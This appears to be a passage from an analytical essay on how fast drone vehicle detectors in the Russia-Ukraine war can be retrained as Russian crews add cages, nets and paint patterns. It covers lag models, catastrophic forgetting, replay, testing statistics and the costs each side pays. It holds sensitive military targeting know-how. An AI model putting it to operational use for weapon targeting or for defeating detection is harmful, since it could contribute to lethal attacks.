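Halving the retraining lag halves the loss if the lag is already shorter than the time between new vehicle forms. If the lag is much longer, reducing it doesn't help unless it falls below that time. For example, a team that faces a new form every 14 days gains nothing by cutting its lag from 60 days to 28.

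The formula assumes that each form appears at its full share, s, and is then replaced by the next, but real forms spread gradually. If the share rises steadily from zero to s over the T days, the loss at T = 60 and L = 14 falls from 2.8 points to 0.3, because the model is updated while the form is still rare. But a rare form provides few training images, so L would probably be longer.

Old forms also tend to stay in use, which makes slow retraining more harmful. If the lag is 28 days, a new form appears every 14 days and each form stays on 30 percent of vehicles, there are always two forms the detector has not been trained on. Together they cover 60 percent of vehicles, and recall falls to 0.56 instead of 0.68.

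The formula also assumes that recall recovers fully after the update. In TNO's tests, edited photographs recovered only about 60 percent of the accuracy lost to nets and foliage. If an update closed 60 percent of the gap, recall on the new form would rise from 0.4 to 0.64, and average recall at T = 60 would be about 0.74 instead of 0.77. More than half of the loss would then come after the update, so improving the update could raise average recall more than delivering it sooner.

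T is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as a new form. The first sheds appeared in April 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Russia tests new anti-drone “porcupine” tank. Ukraine's drones still win* (2025) described a fighting vehicle with long metal spikes in May 2025. In January 2026, Euromaidan Press reported a cage that turns with the turret, and striped trucks appeared in May. Militarnyi's *Grilles, Chains, and Protection for Troops* (2026) reported a factory-made cage kit for the BTR-82A troop carrier in October, and Axe's *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor* (2026) described green nylon nets in November. These six forms appeared over 31 months, or about one every six months. At that rate, a 14-day lag would barely reduce recall. But three different turtle tanks appeared within about a week in April 2024, and if each caused different detection errors, T was only a few days.

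The pace may also be increasing. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's next drone-beating tech* (2025) judged that Russian anti-drone innovations were coming faster, although its example, a tank with branching metal rods, was only a concept. The factory kit could instead slow the pace. It may put the same cage on many vehicles, which raises s but also gives developers many similar examples of a form they need to learn only once.

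### Forgetting and replay

An update can also make a model worse at recognising older vehicle forms. Training it only on new images penalises only its errors on those images, so its weights can change in ways that ruin its performance on the old ones. Researchers call a sudden loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a YOLO-type detector on three collections of thermal images of drones, one after another. Its mAP50 on the first collection fell from 0.67 to 0.64 after training on the second. The third contained almost only tiny targets. After training on it without protection against forgetting, the detector scored 0.07 on the first collection and found no large targets. A vehicle-recognition model retrained on distant footage of motorcycles could similarly fail to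 recognize nearby tanks.

The weights changed less in the third stage than in the second, even though the detector forgot about 17 times as much. A developer therefore can't judge how much a model has forgotten by how much its weights changed, and has to retest it on old images.

The usual protection is replay, which mixes some old images into the new training set. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 300 old images, one for every four new ones, with equal numbers from four size groups. This cut the loss from 0.61 to 0.31 when software picked the most typical images in each group, and to 0.22 when it picked images at random. Each result comes from one training run, so the difference is only weak evidence that random selection works better. Both methods kept some ability to find large targets.

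Careful selection helped more in *Learning on the Fly* (Nae, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a very small YOLO model on five classes in sequence, three of them similar-looking ground vehicles. With 5 percent of the old images replayed, the average score was 61 when the images were chosen at random and 83 when they were those on which the model had got worse. At 50 percent, both methods scored about 88.

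Ukrainian developers probably have more storage than these researchers assumed. They train on the ministry's servers, which already hold the old images, so they can retrain on everything if they have the time, but it isn't clear that they should. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of malware-generated web addresses on each year from 2020 to 2025, and brief yearly updates generally worked better than retraining from scratch on all past data. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) found that the best updating method for one small model scored 0.85, against 0.87 for full retraining, where 0.5 is chance. Updating was also about 155 times faster, but without any protection against forgetting it scored only 0.59.

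The lag model can be used to calculate how much forgetting is acceptable. In the example, an update adds 12 points to overall recall, but if recall on the other 70 percent of vehicles drops by f points, that loss subtracts 0.7 × f. The update lowers overall recall on balance if f exceeds about 17 points. For a form found on only 2 percent of vehicles, the gain is 0.8 points, and losing one point on all other vehicles cancels it out. A developer may therefore be right to leave a turtle tank out of the next update.

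Small onboard models also have limited capacity. Eight vehicle types with six kinds of covering make 48 combinations, or 96 if the model has to handle both daylight and thermal images. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) describes a detector small enough to run on a microcontroller. It showed no forgetting but was much less accurate than full-size models. A larger model runs more slowly, and the model Nae and colleagues used already ran at only about five frames a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Broad classes reduce the number of labels, but the model still has to learn what each combination looks like.

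### Testing on rare forms

Rare forms are also hard to test because small samples leave a wide margin of error. If an updated model finds 40 of 50 turtle tanks, its measured recall is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 91 percent. That is precise enough to show an improvement over a recall of 40 percent, but not to choose between two updates that differ by five percentage points.

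This simple margin is also somewhat too narrow for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models, where the statistics are the same. With 100 test items, they found that 95 percent intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 67 to 89 percent for the turtle tanks. The two methods differ most for perfect scores. If a model finds ten tanks out of ten, the simple margin is zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 72 to 100 percent.

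Repeated pictures of the same tank make the result much less certain. Suppose the 50 images show five tanks, ten times each, and the correlation between results for the same tank is 0.5. The images then carry about as much information as nine independent ones:

50 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 9

The margin grows to about 26 points.

Checking whether the retrained model has forgotten common vehicles takes far more images. A developer would need about 9,600 independent examples to measure recall on those vehicles to within 0.8 points, the drop that would cancel the gain from a form found on 2 percent of vehicles. Running the old and new models on the same images reduces that number, and the ministry has plenty of images of ordinary tanks and trucks. Images of the rare form are scarce, however, and any used for testing can't be used for training.

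Waiting another 14 days for more examples would raise L from 14 to 28 days and lower average recall at T = 60 from 0.77 to 0.74. For a form that is common and badly recognised, it would be better to release the update after a rough test and check it more carefully later. For a rare form, the possible gain is too small to justify the risk of releasing the update early.

### What each side pays

Russian crews have to modify each vehicle, while Ukrainian developers label each new type of modification once and then update every drone. In a hypothetical example, painting a truck takes ten hours. Collecting and labelling images, then training and testing the model, takes 500 hours, and updating 6,000 drones at five minutes each takes another 500. The Ukrainian total of 1,000 hours equals the time needed to paint 100 trucks.

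If the Russians paint 3,000 of 10,000 vehicles, they spend 30,000 hours, and the Ukrainians spend 1,000 on a full update of their model. If the Russians paint only 50, they spend 500 hours, half as much as the full update takes. But those 50 are 0.5 percent of the vehicles, so ignoring them would reduce the model's overall recall by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the Ukrainians can wait to see if the pattern spreads.

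Hours of work aren't equally valuable. Painters are easier to find than people who can train and test a detector, and an update may involve several specialised models. The Russians also lose the use of each truck while they paint it. For drones that units use up quickly, the Ukrainians can avoid most of the work of updating by installing the new model only at the factory, but the lag then grows by the number of days it takes to use up the old stock.

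The comparison favours the Russians more when they use cages and nets, because this armour remains just as hard to penetrate even if a retrained detector recognises caged tanks perfectly. Euromaidan Press notes that the armour makes Ukrainian drone operations more expensive.

Ukraine also copies some of these designs. Its version of the rotating turret cage appeared a few weeks after the Russian blueprints. Developers could film these copies from every angle without waiting for Russian vehicles to appear, which would shorten the lag.

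### Must cheap disguise win?

The best argument for cheap disguise is that crews can invent patterns faster than developers can retrain. In the lag model, however, introducing a new pattern every 14 days instead of every 60 lowers average recall by only nine more points. To change patterns that often, the Russians would have to repaint 3,000 of their 10,000 vehicles every two weeks, which would take 375 full-time painters. They would also need to know that each new pattern works.

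A cheaper method would be to give every truck its own pattern and never repaint it. This would defeat a model that has to be trained on each pattern separately, but not one that has learned to recognise trucks under any pattern. No published test shows which case is closer to the truth for striped trucks.

The closest evidence is encouraging for the developers. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) defended an aerial car detector against printed patches placed on car roofs to hide the cars. Using fewer than 1,000 labelled images, they blacked out the background and covered part of each car with random pixels, then added the original images back into the training set. The detector's confidence on attacked cars was up to 0.32 higher than with earlier defences, and it stayed above 0.90 on ordinary cars. Training on random patches therefore helped even though they looked nothing like the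 attacker's. But a patch covers only part of a roof, while painting a truck or adding a shed changes far more of the vehicle's appearance.

Disguise is most likely to succeed where disguises change faster than the model is updated, many vehicles carry the new ones, and the old model recognises them poorly. If crews also learn quickly which disguises work, they can keep choosing the ones with the lowest r1.

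### Must more data win?

Ukraine's millions of labelled frames don't guarantee that its models will recognise new disguises either. Fontana and colleagues ran more than 600 simulations in which they trained detectors on deepfake collections in order of release. With several training methods, detectors stayed accurate on old generators, but they did little better than chance on generators not yet released. They argue that each generator leaves its own kind of trace, so knowledge of the old ones doesn't transfer. A caged tank has more in common with a bare one than new deepfakes have with old ones, so a detector should do better on it than on a new kind of deepfake, though how much better depends on the form of the modification.

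More footage also doesn't automatically provide more labels, although automatic labelling can help. Nae and colleagues used a general vision model to label 14,400 frames, and people had to correct only about 200 of them. But those frames showed ordinary objects in a laboratory rather than modified tanks that resemble sheds.

Extra data is useful if it shortens the lag or raises r1, the recall on a form before the update. With a new form every 60 days and a 28-day lag, halving the lag raises average recall from 0.74 to 0.77, as does raising r1 from 0.4 to 0.6. With a new form every 14 days, halving the lag leaves average recall at 0.68, while raising r1 increases it to 0.74. If the enemy changes disguises that quickly, developers would gain more from training in advance on many varied and artificial coverings than from responding faster to each new one.
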